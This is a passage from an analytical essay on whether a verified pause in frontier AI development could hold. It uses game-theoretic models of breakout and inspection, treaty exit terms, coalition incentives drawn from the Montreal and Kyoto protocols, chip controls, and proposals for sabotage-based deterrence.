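The second assumption is that the cheat can run its entire national programme in secret. If inspectors were watching the declared data centres, it would have to use hidden chips. Plan A estimates that a search would miss about 1.5 per cent of existing chips. A follower limited to that share of its own compute would do research at about 12 per cent of its normal speed, and by the constant-speed formula it would need roughly 26 months to catch up instead of 12. Inspectors could then be half as effective and still deter it. But a small programme is harder to find, so a cheat must choose between a fast breakout that inspectors will probably notice and a slow one that they may miss.

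### What would move the date?

The table shows how long the pause can hold when one assumption changes and the others stay as they were.

| Change | Last month in which the pause can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Inspection costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Inspection costs twice as much | Never holds |
| The leader needs one month to restart | 14.8 |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
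| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research | 25.5 |

The model stops applying at month 31.8 of Gan's assumed 36-month pause, because a breakout begun after that could not succeed before the agreed restart. If inspection cost twice as much, an agreement would be ruled out from the first day, because the window would have to be 13.8 months long and it is only 12. An agreement therefore depends on cheap inspection, which strengthens the case for developing the tools before negotiations begin.

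A country can shorten its restart time by keeping engineers and chips ready. Inspectors would have difficulty telling whether it was preparing to respond to a rival's breakout or to start its own, so they would need to know how much readiness the agreement allows.

The most attractive change may be to require the follower to match the leader's safety research, because this is useful even if nobody ever cheats. In this model, the follower normally does half as much as the leader. If it agrees to do the same amount and inspectors check, the risk of catastrophe in Gan's simulation of a 36-month pause falls by about a third. Applying the same cut to the example lowers the risk of pausing together from 10 to 6.8 per cent and raises the value of cooperating from 2.5 to 2.6. That justifies more inspection and leaves each country with less to gain from cheating, so the critical window falls from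 6.89 to 5.44 months. The benefit disappears if checking the safety research adds more than 27 per cent to the cost of inspection. A country that broke the agreement would also lose the benefit, which is another reason to comply.

### Do close rivals have less time?

A more capable follower catches up sooner, so a pause between near-equals is harder to protect. A follower with as much compute as the leader, but still six months behind, would need only 4.4 months to catch up. Deterring it from cheating would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main example, and neither country would pay for that. If inspection cost half as much, an agreement could at least begin.

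China may be closer to the United States in compute than the example assumes. In the example, the follower's own research produces as much as 1.7 per cent of the leader's compute would. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an Epoch AI count that attributes 1.12 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to China. Even if the United States owned all the others, China would have about 6 per cent as many. In Gan's calculations, a follower with about 7 per cent of the leader's compute catches up in 9.1 months, and the pause can hold only until month 8. Chip counts are a crude guide to research capacity, but they suggest that 18.9 months is too long for these two countries if the other assumptions are right.

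If the two countries were equally capable, any breakout would immediately put the cheating country ahead, so how long a pause could hold would depend mainly on how large a lead decides the contest. If a six-month lead is enough, no pause can hold at the baseline cost. If it takes 12 months of full-speed progress, a pause can hold until month 12.4. If the cheating country has to reach AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, which takes 18 months at full speed, a pause can hold until month 22.8.

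Gan fixes the leader's breakout time at 12 months in the main example, although the leader's compute grows too. If that time shrinks as it does between equals, the follower has less and less time to respond to an American breakout, and the pause again fails after month 12.4. Beijing would therefore have as much reason as Washington to worry about shrinking breakout times.

A leader that expects to win the race creates a further problem. If the leader would gain 55 per cent of strategic control in a race instead of half, the follower, with a smaller share, values cooperation less and is relatively more tempted by an unanswered breakout. The date then moves earlier, to month 10.8, or to month 2.9 if the leader would gain 60 per cent. This result and Roussel and colleagues' model both suggest that a follower needs to gain more from a pause than a safer second place.

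The follower's breakout might also achieve little. If it began on the first day and the leader waited out the full 36 months, the follower would overtake the frozen models, but it would then lose the benefit of diffusion and slow down. After restarting, the leader would still reach the final milestone first, in month 39.6. The danger in the main example therefore depends on a temporary lead being valuable in itself, for instance because the follower could use it in a military confrontation.

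### Would anyone carry out the threat?

Deterrence fails if a country that cheats expects the other to do nothing. In the main example, the threat to restart is believable because a country that discovers a breakout gets a payoff of 1.0 by restarting and 0.6 by waiting. Restarting recovers its share of strategic control, but it costs money and doubles the risk of catastrophe from 20 to 40 per cent. A country therefore has less reason to restart if a two-sided race is more dangerous.

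The example assumes much lower risks than the scenario behind the model. Gan takes that scenario from the AI Futures Project, whose own worked example puts the chance of catastrophe at 75 per cent when a single developer goes at full speed. With two countries racing, the model gives 80 per cent. At that risk, racing is worth 0.2 × 3 − 0.8, or −0.2, while waiting is worth at least zero, so the leader would rather let the breakout succeed than race. The follower knows this, so no amount of monitoring will deter it.

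In this scenario, safety research during the pause gradually makes a race more survivable, and the threat of a race becomes believable after 6.1 months. The usual time limit applies from then on, and cooperation fails after month 10.4. For the first six months, something other than the threat of a race would have to protect the agreement.

If full-speed development by one country carries a lower risk of 25 per cent, the threat to restart is believable from the first day. But the countries then gain so little from pausing that they will pay for hardly any inspection, and the pause can hold only until month 0.1, or month 5.3 if inspection costs half as much.

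The high-risk result also depends on how dangerous a country thinks it would be to advance alone. With the other values unchanged, it would want to break out of a pause that carries a 2.3 per cent risk only if it put the risk of advancing alone below about 29 per cent. If a lone breakout is nearly as dangerous as a race, no country that understood this would attempt one. The pause is in danger if a country believes that superintelligence would be safe in its own hands but catastrophic in a race, which is roughly the view of some advocates of a national lead.

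In the LessWrong model, the threat to race if the other side cheated was always believable, because a second builder added no danger. If a second builder does add danger, governments need a response to cheating that doesn't involve racing. They could withhold a key to the cheat's declared data centres, if somebody built a system that allowed it. That threat would be easier to believe because carrying it out would make nobody less safe.

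### What if one country pauses alone?

Gan also uses the scenario to compare a joint pause with a pause by the leader alone, assuming that each pausing country continues its safety research.

| Policy | Chance of catastrophe if the first to finish ends the danger |
|---|---|
| Both race | 80% |
| The leader pauses alone for 12 months | 29% |
| Both pause for 12 months | 27% |
| Both pause for 24 months | 7% |
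| Both pause for 36 months | 2.3% |

For the first year, a pause by the leader alone does almost as much good as a joint one. But after 12 months the leader has used up its entire lead, whereas two countries that pause together can keep going. The leader must also use the time for safety research. If it does none and gives the freed compute to customers, the risk is 71 per cent.

The figures assume that the first country to reach the final milestone can make the other's systems harmless. If it can't, the other country's programme remains dangerous until it reaches that milestone too. The risk is then 99 per cent if both countries race, 94 per cent if only the leader pauses and 79 per cent if both pause for 24 months. The argument for pausing alone is therefore much weaker for anyone who doubts that the winner could protect the world from everyone else's mistakes.

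Some domestic rules raise the global risk when the follower keeps racing. One rule in the model slows development whenever the monthly risk would exceed a ceiling. The risk from the leader's own systems then falls from 75 to 65 per cent, but the global risk rises from 80 to 97 per cent. Another rule, which makes researchers work with models that are several months old, lowers the risk from the leader's systems to 68 per cent and raises the global risk to 87 per cent. Both rules slow the leader late in development, when systems are most dangerous, and let a less careful follower catch up at that point.

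A rule that spreads the delay more evenly does better. If the leader devotes 5 per cent of its compute to more capable systems and 25 per cent to safety throughout, the global risk falls to 41 per cent. The results therefore give a reason to design domestic rules carefully, but no general reason to avoid them. A regulator who looked only at domestic laboratories would pick the wrong rule.

The leader can also lengthen the pause it takes alone by slowing the follower. Halving the rate of diffusion, for example through better protection of algorithms, extends the longest pause from 12 to 15.2 months and cuts the risk from 29 to 18 per cent. Halving the growth of the follower's research capacity, which represents chip controls, extends it to 13.4 months and cuts the risk to 24 per cent. Gan doesn't estimate how hard either would be to achieve. In a negotiated pause, the follower would also have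 to accept such measures, which it may see as an attempt to keep it in second place.

### How far to trust the dates

Gan acknowledges that no evidence supports the values placed on survival and strategic control, and the cost of inspection is also an assumption. The pace of development and the follower's catch-up time come from the AI Futures Project's judgements, and the 81 per cent share for diffusion is the value that makes the model match them. The paper is a preprint by a single author, who used Anthropic's Claude to derive and check the algebra and then checked the output himself. The central condition follows from the stated payoffs. The direction of change over time is also more secure than the dates, because a research programme closes a fixed gap sooner as it grows. Doubling the length of full-speed development to 36 months moves the final date only from month 18.9 to 19.1.

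The game is also simpler than any real agreement. Its inspectors never raise a false alarm, but in practice a mistaken accusation could set off the race the agreement was meant to prevent. The model covers one review date at a time, so it leaves out the value of future cooperation, which might make both sides more careful. However, renewing the agreement would not return the danger to its starting level, because the danger comes from the compute that has accumulated since development stopped.

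The most important omission is probably the harm inspection can do to a country's security, which Coe and Vaynman describe. Suppose that the secrets inspectors learn reduce each country's gain by a further 0.5. The gain left to cover monitoring falls from 1.5 to 1.0, the critical window rises to 10.3 months, and the pause fails just before month 6. If the reduction exceeds about 0.64, no agreement is possible even on the first day. Monitoring methods that reveal less to inspectors therefore extend a pause, as cheaper methods do.

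### Can the threat of a race restrain rivals indefinitely?

The countries in Gan's model use their threat once. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh show how the same threat could restrain two firms for as long as they care about future profits. Both firms develop no faster than safety research advances, and if either breaks this rule, both race forever. When the danger is moderate, this arrangement works if and only if each firm values lasting restraint more than lasting competition. Racing is then each firm's best response to a racing rival, so the threat is credible.

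A delay in seeing a rival's progress makes cheating more rewarding, and how much delay the arrangement can survive depends on the danger.

- If the danger is low, the firms race however quickly each would find out about the other.
- If it is moderate, restraint survives delays up to a certain length.
- If it is high, restraint survives any delay, because each firm prefers to go slowly even after the other has cheated.

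The earlier example has thresholds of 0.5 and 1. With a discount rate of 3 and a constant risk whenever AI is ahead of safety research, the longest tolerable delay is three times as long at a risk of 0.75 as at 0.6, and seven times as long at 0.9. At a risk of 1 or more, there is no limit. A greater danger therefore gives inspectors more time, whereas in Gan's scenario it could make the threat empty. The results differ mainly because a second developer adds no danger in Fudenberg and Koh's model, so a firm in front gains safety by slowing down and needs no threat to do so.

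The model may understate the case for restraint between the United States and China, because a firm in it loses only its profits in a disaster. A government that also cared about its citizens' lives would accept restraint at a lower risk of disaster.

Other differences make restraint harder between states. Firms have to release products to earn money, so their progress eventually becomes public. A government can keep a military system secret until it uses it, so the delay before a rival notices may have no natural end. Firms' profits also change gradually, and a firm that falls behind can still race for what remains. If a state's lead became decisive, its rival would have nothing left to race for, and the threat of racing would no longer deter cheating, as happens in the RAND model of repeated choices once AGI is close. Promising to race forever after one violation is also dangerous when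 the evidence may be wrong, so governments would probably want smaller penalties first.

Openness about unfinished systems strengthens restraint, and this idea carries over best from companies to states. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside a company could reveal its progress before release. Between states, inspectors would have to reveal each side's progress.

They would also have to show promptly that a country had stopped. In *Racing to Ruin*, the earlier model in which firms stop for good, Fudenberg and Koh find that if each firm learns too slowly that the other has stopped, the two can keep racing until disaster is certain, which cannot happen when each sees the other stop at once. While the firm that stops first waits for its rival to notice, it falls behind and the danger continues. Governments would avoid that wait if they agreed on a starting date and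 had inspectors in place by then.

### How should a pause end?

A government deciding whether to join a pause will want to know how it can get out. Finke examined the exit terms of agreements on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, the climate and the ozone layer, and found that they mostly set out how a dissatisfied member may leave. None defined a goal that, once met, would end the treaty.

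Finke assumes a cap on training compute, which governments would raise in steps as conditions were met. He judges possible conditions by whether they track the real danger, whether everyone can tell they have been met, how much freedom they leave each government, and whether earlier treaties have used them successfully.

| Condition for easing the limits | Tracks the danger | Easy to verify | Leaves governments free | Precedent |
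|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed date | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Progress in safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| No serious AI incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A joint international AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |

The condition most closely tied to the danger is also hard to define. Governments could ask a council of experts whether development had become safe, but they might not accept its answer. They could name technical tests in advance, such as proof that a system meets certain safety requirements or an understanding of how it produces its outputs, but researchers don't agree on which tests would be enough. Finke's medium grade for an absence of incidents seems generous, since a quiet period during a halt is weak evidence about more powerful systems, and anyone who wanted to prolong the pause could deliberately cause an incident.

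A fixed date has the opposite weakness. Everyone knows when the pause will end, but it ends whether or not the danger has passed, and companies can spend the final months preparing to resume at full speed. In Gan's model, though, a fixed date gives each side less reason to attempt a breakout near the end, because it would not have time to succeed before development restarted anyway.

As a compromise, Finke recommends a five-year agreement, during which a new organisation would propose the conditions for easing the limits. Those conditions would have to cover uncontrolled AI, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption to society. If governments could not agree on them in time, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. The plan follows the Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, whose members agreed to study the problem before they agreed on measures. Because AI moves faster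 than ozone depletion, the limits on development would apply from the start, and governments would later negotiate the terms for lifting them.

Plan A's pause would also last five years, far longer than the 18.9 months in Gan's main example. A five-year agreement would need some combination of cheaper inspection, matched safety research and slower growth in compute. It may have to limit chip production, though Finke's proposal restricts only the compute used for training.

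A member could also leave early, with four months' notice, if extraordinary events threatened its interests. Finke bases the notice period on the fastest that a frontier data centre has been built so far, about four months, and would drop the clause if no country outside the agreement could catch up. The United States used a similar clause in 2002 to leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which had limited missile defences. North Korea cited one in 2003 when it announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and other members still dispute whether that withdrawal was valid.

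Between Washington and Beijing, open withdrawal would be much less dangerous than a breakout. A country that announces its withdrawal and keeps complying until the notice expires gives its rival time to prepare, so neither gets a head start. Without a legal exit, a government that had changed its mind might cheat instead. But a short notice period weakens the original promise, and each side would have to keep its programme ready to resume within months.

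The rule for what happens if the parties disagree may matter more than the notice period. Under Finke's terms, the pause lapses unless they agree to extend it, so the government that fears AI least can end it by refusing. If the pause instead continued until everyone agreed to lift it, the government that fears AI most could keep it in place, and a country that expected its view of the risk to change would be less willing to sign.

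## Would other countries join?

A pause between the United States and China would leave other countries free to continue developing AI. Scher and colleagues expect the next closest developer to catch up within a couple of years. An 18-month pause might therefore need only the two countries, but a five-year pause would need others to pause too. Those others would benefit from the added safety whether or not they joined, which usually gives countries a good reason not to join.

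### Why do wide treaties achieve so little?

No world government can make a country sign a treaty or keep to it, so a lasting treaty has to be self-enforcing. Members must not gain by leaving, and they must want to carry out any punishment they threaten. The economist Scott Barrett found in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994) that such treaties do little good when many countries are involved. His simpler model in *A Theory of International Cooperation* (1998) shows why.

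Suppose each country that holds back loses 3 but gives every country, including itself, 1. If *k* countries hold back, each of them gets *k* − 3 and every other country gets *k*.

| Countries holding back | Each member gets | Each outsider gets |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −1 | 2 |
| 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 4 | 1 | 4 |
| 5 | 2 | 5 |
| 200 | 197 | – |

A coalition of three breaks even, and four is the smallest that gains. A coalition of five is unstable because if one member leaves, the other four still do better by continuing, and the one that left gets 4 instead of 2. If one of four leaves, the other three gain nothing by continuing. If they would stop, a member that leaves gets 0 instead of 1, so all four stay. If they would continue, it gets 3, so one leaves and three remain. Only three or four countries therefore hold back, however many would benefit.

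In a world of 200 countries, a coalition of four produces a total gain of 788, compared with 39,400 if every country held back. In this model, a treaty can keep many members only when restraint is barely worthwhile. In one of Barrett's examples, there are 150 countries and each gives up 149 by holding back. A treaty that includes all of them can then last, but each country's net gain is only 1.

Making the treaty depend on everyone's signature doesn't solve the problem. If a treaty among five countries takes effect only once all have joined, the fifth can refuse, knowing that the other four would rather go ahead without it than have no treaty. The threat to race forever after one violation has the same weakness. Two countries might carry it out, but a large group would lose so much by ending its pause that it would probably forgive the offender.

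### When one holdout is enough

Barrett's example suits pollution, where every country's restraint helps a little. The danger from superintelligence may be different because a single developer could cause all of it. Suppose five countries can build it. Each still loses 3 by holding back, but now gains 10 if all five hold back and nothing if any of them builds.

A country that expects the other four to pause gets 7 by joining them and 0 by staying out. It can't free-ride, because a pause by only four countries is worthless. For the same reason, a rule that the treaty takes effect only when all five have joined is now believable. The full coalition is stable, and it would be just as stable with 20 capable countries.

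But nobody joining is also an equilibrium. A country that holds back while another builds loses 3 and gains nothing, so this is a stag hunt with more than two players. Joining is worthwhile only when the chance that all the others hold back exceeds 30 per cent. With one other country, a government has to be 30 per cent sure that country will hold back. If the others decide independently, it has to be 74 per cent sure of each when there are four, and 87 per cent when there are nine. Self-interest can support a pause among many capable countries, but the more countries there are, the more each has to trust every other.

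The main danger may lie between these two cases. If five developers each carried an independent 20 per cent risk of catastrophe, the combined risk would be 67 per cent. The first to stop would lower it to 59 per cent, and the last would lower it from 20 per cent to zero. Each country that joins therefore reduces the risk by more than the one before, so the last holdout can demand the most in return for signing.

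Most countries can't build frontier AI at all, so they give up nothing at present by holding back, and their restraint makes no one safer. Free riding is therefore a much smaller problem than it is with climate change, though countries could still leave others to pay for inspections. A MIRI post on countries that stay outside its proposed treaty predicts that small states will hesitate to join because monitoring would cost them a lot relative to their economies. It suggests that the large founding members pay for most of the early work.

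### Montreal and Kyoto

Two environmental treaties show how much these incentives matter. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, and nearly every country joined. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 asked rich countries to cut greenhouse gases by about 5 per cent on average. The United States never ratified it, and developing countries joined without having to cut anything. Barrett (2008) compares the two treaties in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, and the last column below applies his comparison to AI.

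| | Montreal | Kyoto | A verified pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countries with limits | Rich and poor, with more time for the poor | Rich countries only | Every country able to build frontier AI |
| Cost of restraint | Modest, because substitutes existed | High, because it meant replacing fossil fuels | Disputed, and possibly high |
| Benefit | Large, including fewer deaths from skin cancer | Distant, with some winners from gradual warming | Very large if the danger is real |
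| Help for poorer members | A fund that paid their costs | Limited payments for individual projects | Could include access to existing AI |
| Treatment of outsiders | A ban on trade in the chemicals | No penalty | Could include a ban on selling them chips |

Costs and benefits explain much of this. Barrett judged the benefit of protecting the ozone layer to be so large that every industrial country would have wanted to ban the chemicals even if no other country had. Sunstein (2011), in *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, likewise attributes American support for the Montreal Protocol and rejection of the Kyoto Protocol to the costs and benefits Americans expected from each. Daniel Magraw replied that the comparison understates the differences between the two problems and that cost-benefit analysis is an unreliable guide.

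The terms of the treaty also mattered. Montreal banned members from trading in the chemicals, or in products containing them, with non-members. Members never had to impose the ban, because the threat was enough. Outsiders believed the threat because carrying it out would have helped members by preventing leakage, the movement of production to countries without limits. Poorer countries also had a financial reason to join, because a fund covered their costs. Rich countries had paid $2.27 billion into it by July 2007.

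Kyoto's penalties were almost useless. A country that exceeded its limit by 100 tonnes would have to cut an extra 130 tonnes in the next period, but it could refuse to agree to a new limit unless it was generous. In 2005 Canada's emissions were about 30 per cent above its target, and the government had given up on meeting it. The World Trade Organization's penalties work better because the injured country imposes them. When the United States put illegal tariffs on steel in 2002, the European Union prepared tariffs on politically sensitive goods such as Florida citrus fruit, and the United States dropped its tariffs before the European ones took effect.

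An AI pause would share the Montreal Protocol's most useful feature: members control a product that outsiders need, in this case chips. Refusing to sell chips to a country that is still racing punishes it and makes members safer, so they would have good reason to follow through. But a verified pause resembles the Kyoto Protocol in what it asks of industry. The companies that made the ozone-destroying chemicals were also the best placed to sell the replacements, whereas AI companies would lose the product they have invested in most heavily. Governments would also have stopped using the chemicals even if others had not, but few would stop building frontier AI alone.

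Leakage would also be harder to prevent than it was under Montreal. Companies could move research abroad, and a few experienced researchers could help a foreign project a great deal. MIRI also proposes banning imports of AI services from countries outside the agreement. Customs officials and regulators could probably enforce this for services sold openly, but they could hardly identify every product designed with the help of foreign AI. The Montreal negotiators gave up a similar ban on goods made with the chemicals but not containing them, because experts thought it was not feasible.

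### Which countries matter, and what would they want?

| Group | Examples | Main loss from joining | Main gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Able to build frontier AI | United States, China | The chance to win the race | Protection from the rival's mistakes, and from its victory |
| Suppliers of chips and equipment | Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea | Sales to companies that are racing | Safety, and influence over the terms |
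| Hosts of large data centres | Malaysia, United Arab Emirates | Income, and control over the chips | Continued access to chips and AI services |
| Everyone else | Most countries | The option of building frontier AI later | Safety at almost no cost |

The suppliers are in the most awkward position, because they profit from a race between two rich customers and would lose more than anyone from a halt in chip production. But every link in the supply chain is essential, so a single supplier could limit chip production on its own. If the Netherlands alone stopped exporting ASML's lithography machines, a country without machines of its own could not start making the most advanced chips, whatever Taiwan and South Korea did. Suppliers would probably expect compensation, and they have enough bargaining power to get it.

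Countries that host data centres matter because, if they stayed outside the agreement, they could let a foreign company keep training AI there or take over the machines in a crisis. MIRI thinks most countries with many advanced chips could be persuaded to join, since they depend heavily on trade with the United States, China or both. The draft treaty would be hard to leave, though, because a departing member would have to spend 12 months helping to neutralise its large chip clusters and other means of building superintelligence. This requirement protects the remaining members but gives hesitant governments another reason not to sign.

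In an AI race, middle powers such as Britain, France, Japan and India would end up depending on whoever wins. Forethought, a research organisation, advises them against building frontier AI because catching up with the United States would be very hard. It suggests that they keep some leverage in other ways, for instance by building factories and robots that powerful AI would need, or by retaining nuclear forces that could survive an attack. A pause would be an easier way to protect their position. They would give up a race they would almost certainly lose, and the leaders would stop getting further ahead.

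A country that hopes to catch up one day has less reason to join, because a permanent ban would preserve today's ranking. India has long refused to sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty on similar grounds, objecting that the treaty divides countries into those that may have nuclear weapons and those that may not. A pause that also stops the leading countries is easier to defend, especially if the others get a share of the benefits from existing AI.

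### A closing window

The number of countries whose consent matters is likely to grow. In *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), Peter Barnett of MIRI, who co-wrote the draft treaty, lists 15 developments that could leave governments unable to restrain AI. He rates five as almost impossible to reverse, including better algorithms and the release of a catastrophically dangerous model.

Two of his developments concern the balance of power. If more countries develop advanced AI, an agreement has to satisfy more governments. And if the world becomes more multipolar, with fewer states clearly aligned with Washington or Beijing, the two powers can no longer count on their allies to join. If each capable country were 90 per cent likely to keep its word, independently of the others, the chance that all of them would do so is 81 per cent with two countries, 59 per cent with five and 35 per cent with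 ten. A war between the United States and China would be worse, because it would end the diplomacy and make a decisive weapon more attractive to both.

Most AI chips are in American data centres, but the number in smaller countries is growing rapidly, and smuggled chips leave no sales records for inspectors to follow. Barnett thinks the coalition could manage a few uncooperative states through diplomacy, economic pressure or the threat of force, but not if they held enough untracked chips. Governments that expect a ban may stockpile chips beforehand, so slow negotiations could make the problem worse.

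Once somebody has trained a dangerous model, many countries that could never have built it could run a stolen or published copy. Training may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a cluster of only a few chips can run the trained model. The largest openly released models are about one terabyte, small enough for an ordinary portable drive, and nobody has a way to prove that every copy of a model is gone. The coalition would therefore have to watch small clusters everywhere, including in countries that hardly matter today.

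Barnett recommends tracking chips now and keeping their production concentrated. Governments could require new chips to report their location and steer small buyers towards renting computing power from large, visible data centres. These steps cost little compared with a halt and would be useful under many kinds of regulation. His advice to restrict exports of chipmaking equipment is riskier. Export controls slow the spread of chip factories in the short run, but they give the excluded countries a reason to build a supply chain that nobody else can monitor.

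He argues for acting early because nobody knows where the points of no return are. He doesn't say when it will be too late, and nobody else can say with confidence. It is clear enough, though, that the time to act is running out, because chips, algorithms and published models all spread more easily than governments can recall them.

### Who would start?

Scher and colleagues would start with the United States and China. They think a coalition led by the two could attract nearly every other state, partly through its political weight and partly by offering security and access to AI infrastructure. Starting with these two makes sense if the danger is a weakest-link problem, because other countries' restraint achieves little until the two leaders have stopped. It also keeps the first negotiation small. But if only those two hold vetoes, other countries may think they are dividing the world between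 them. When Britain brought climate change to the United Nations Security Council, many countries without a seat there were angry that a few powers might decide for everyone.

European governments could instead build a group of their own. The Centre for Future Generations' *AI preparedness* recommends that the European Union work with Britain, Canada, Japan, South Korea and India, outside the American and Chinese camps. Its aim is influence over AI in general, a much more modest goal than a pause. In a bolder version, middle powers would agree on which research to forbid and impose the same escalating sanctions on anyone who carried it out, including the superpowers. The sanctions could begin only once the group had a fifth of the world's output and a fifth of its population, so that the first members wouldn't have to act alone.

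The European Union and those five partners would pass both tests, with roughly a third of world output and more than a quarter of the world's people, but without India they would fall well short on population. They would also include the makers of the lithography machines and of much of the advanced memory. But Washington could deal with them one at a time, offering Japan or South Korea better terms on trade or defence in return for leaving. A European coalition therefore seems more likely to bring the two leaders into negotiations than to force them to stop. It could also prepare inspection methods and promise in advance to join any agreement they reached.

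### Rewards and chip supplies

Sharing benefits is the gentlest way to bring in a holdout. MIRI would give members access to the coalition's computing clusters for approved uses, and would give poorer countries technical help. Barrett thinks the Paris climate agreement needed something similar. Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail* reports that he would have had other countries pay India the difference in cost between coal and a cleaner source of energy, and penalize it if it refused. For AI, the equivalent is to make cheap access to good existing models worth more to a country than trying to build better ones on its own. That should appeal to a country that wants AI for medicine and economic growth, but it won't satisfy one that wants military superiority.

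Withholding chips works on both kinds of country. An outsider with few chips could not train a frontier model in a reasonable time, and its supply would shrink as they wore out. MIRI thinks that if the coalition included the United States, China and their close allies, it would be virtually impossible for anyone else to make state-of-the-art AI hardware.

Better algorithms could offset much of the effect of denying chips to outsiders. Barnett cites estimates that the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. If an outsider lost a fifth of its chips every year while its algorithms became three times as efficient, the effective size of the model it could train would still grow 2.4-fold annually. Denying chips would therefore delay outsiders, but the length of the delay depends on whether research also slows.

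For that reason, MIRI would forbid people in member countries from funding, teaching or otherwise assisting banned research anywhere in the world. Researchers who moved abroad to continue it would risk arrest, while those who stayed would get paid positions in safer work. The paid positions seem the better part of the plan, because the threat of arrest might drive some scientists to the outside projects that the coalition most wants to deprive of support.

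### Sanctions, sabotage and force

If rewards and chip controls failed, the coalition could turn to wider sanctions. MIRI points to North Korea, which suffered crippling sanctions after it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty. But North Korea kept its nuclear weapons, which shows that a determined government can bear great hardship for a weapon it thinks it needs. Iran, MIRI's other example, also faced repeated sabotage. The Stuxnet computer worm, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, destroyed many of its centrifuges without ending the programme. Delaying an AI programme may be more useful than delaying a nuclear one, if safety researchers use the time well.

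The draft treaty would recognise a right to carry out narrow cyber and military operations against facilities developing superintelligence if other methods had failed, according to MIRI's *Summary*. MIRI's *The Coalition* describes the purpose as defeating a common threat, whereas alliances such as NATO exist to deter one. The paper considers a case in which either Washington or Beijing is fairly sure that superintelligence would kill everyone, while the other has doubts.

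In their 2025 paper *Superintelligence Strategy*, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang say they expect a state to sabotage any rival AI project that seemed about to give its owner dominance. The state might begin with spying and cyberattacks and, in the extreme case, bomb the data centres. If every major power can do this to the others, none has much to gain from racing to build superintelligence. They call this form of deterrence mutual assured AI malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They want governments to make it more stable by explaining in advance what would provoke an attack and by keeping AI facilities vulnerable to disruption. Their scheme would not stop AI development, since states could keep advancing at a similar pace to one another.

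Critics doubt the comparison with nuclear weapons. A nuclear power can wait until it is attacked and then retaliate, but sabotage has to come before the rival's system is finished. Governments would have to guess from outside how close a project was to completion, and might strike too early or too late. A state that feared sabotage could spread its training over many sites or bury its data centres. Even a successful attack might destroy only the building, if copies of the model were elsewhere. The proposal's defenders can answer that powerful states will consider sabotage whether or not anyone plans for it, so it is better for them to agree on warnings than to surprise each other.

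Whether the threat deters a holdout depends on how likely it thinks a catastrophe is. In the running example, where winning is worth 1 and a catastrophe −9, a country that puts the risk of catastrophe at 5 per cent expects to gain 0.5 by building alone. If it would lose 0.5 when its project was sabotaged, the coalition needs at least an even chance of stopping the project to deter it. A country that puts the risk at 20 per cent expects to lose by building alone, so the coalition doesn't need to threaten it.

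The country making the threat faces a harder choice. At a 20 per cent risk, its expected payoff is −2.6 if a rival builds alone. Sabotage with an even chance of success would raise that by 1.3. If war were as bad as a catastrophe, the government could accept up to a 14 per cent chance of starting one. At a 5 per cent risk it could still accept almost 8 per cent, mostly because it fears losing the race. Barnett expects leaders worried enough to stop their own companies to carry out their threats against other countries. These figures suggest he may be right, and that such threats would be very dangerous between nuclear powers.

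A small country could do far less damage in retaliation than the United States or China could, and it would have no powerful protector if the two made a joint demand. Although force is hardest to use against the United States and China, which matter most, the threat of it is therefore most believable against the countries least able to build superintelligence.

### Does a pause kept by threats still serve each country's interest?

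A government that stops because it fears being bombed is acting out of self-interest in the sense that it prefers stopping to an alternative that someone else has made worse. The argument for a verified pause depends on a stronger claim, that each country would be better off if all of them stopped, judged by its own view of the danger and without anyone's threats. A holdout that thinks superintelligence is safe would be giving up something it values to protect others from a risk it doesn't believe in.

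Penalties are compatible with the stronger claim when a country has accepted them in advance. Two governments in a prisoner's dilemma may both prefer a pause with penalties to a race, because the penalties that bind each government also reassure it that the other will comply. The Montreal trade ban was partly such a penalty, since members agreed to a rule that would have applied to them if they had left. Sanctions on a country that never consented need a different defence, usually the moral argument that nobody has a right to gamble with other people's lives. That argument would apply even if the holdout stood to gain from the gamble.

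A country that shares the fear will help inspectors look for hidden projects, including those of its own companies. One that joins under threat will comply where others can see it and look for ways around the rules elsewhere, and it may resume development as soon as the coalition is distracted or divided. Coercion could still extend an American and Chinese pause to a few reluctant states, but it could hardly create that pause, because neither power can force the other to stop without risking the kind of catastrophe they would be trying to avoid.
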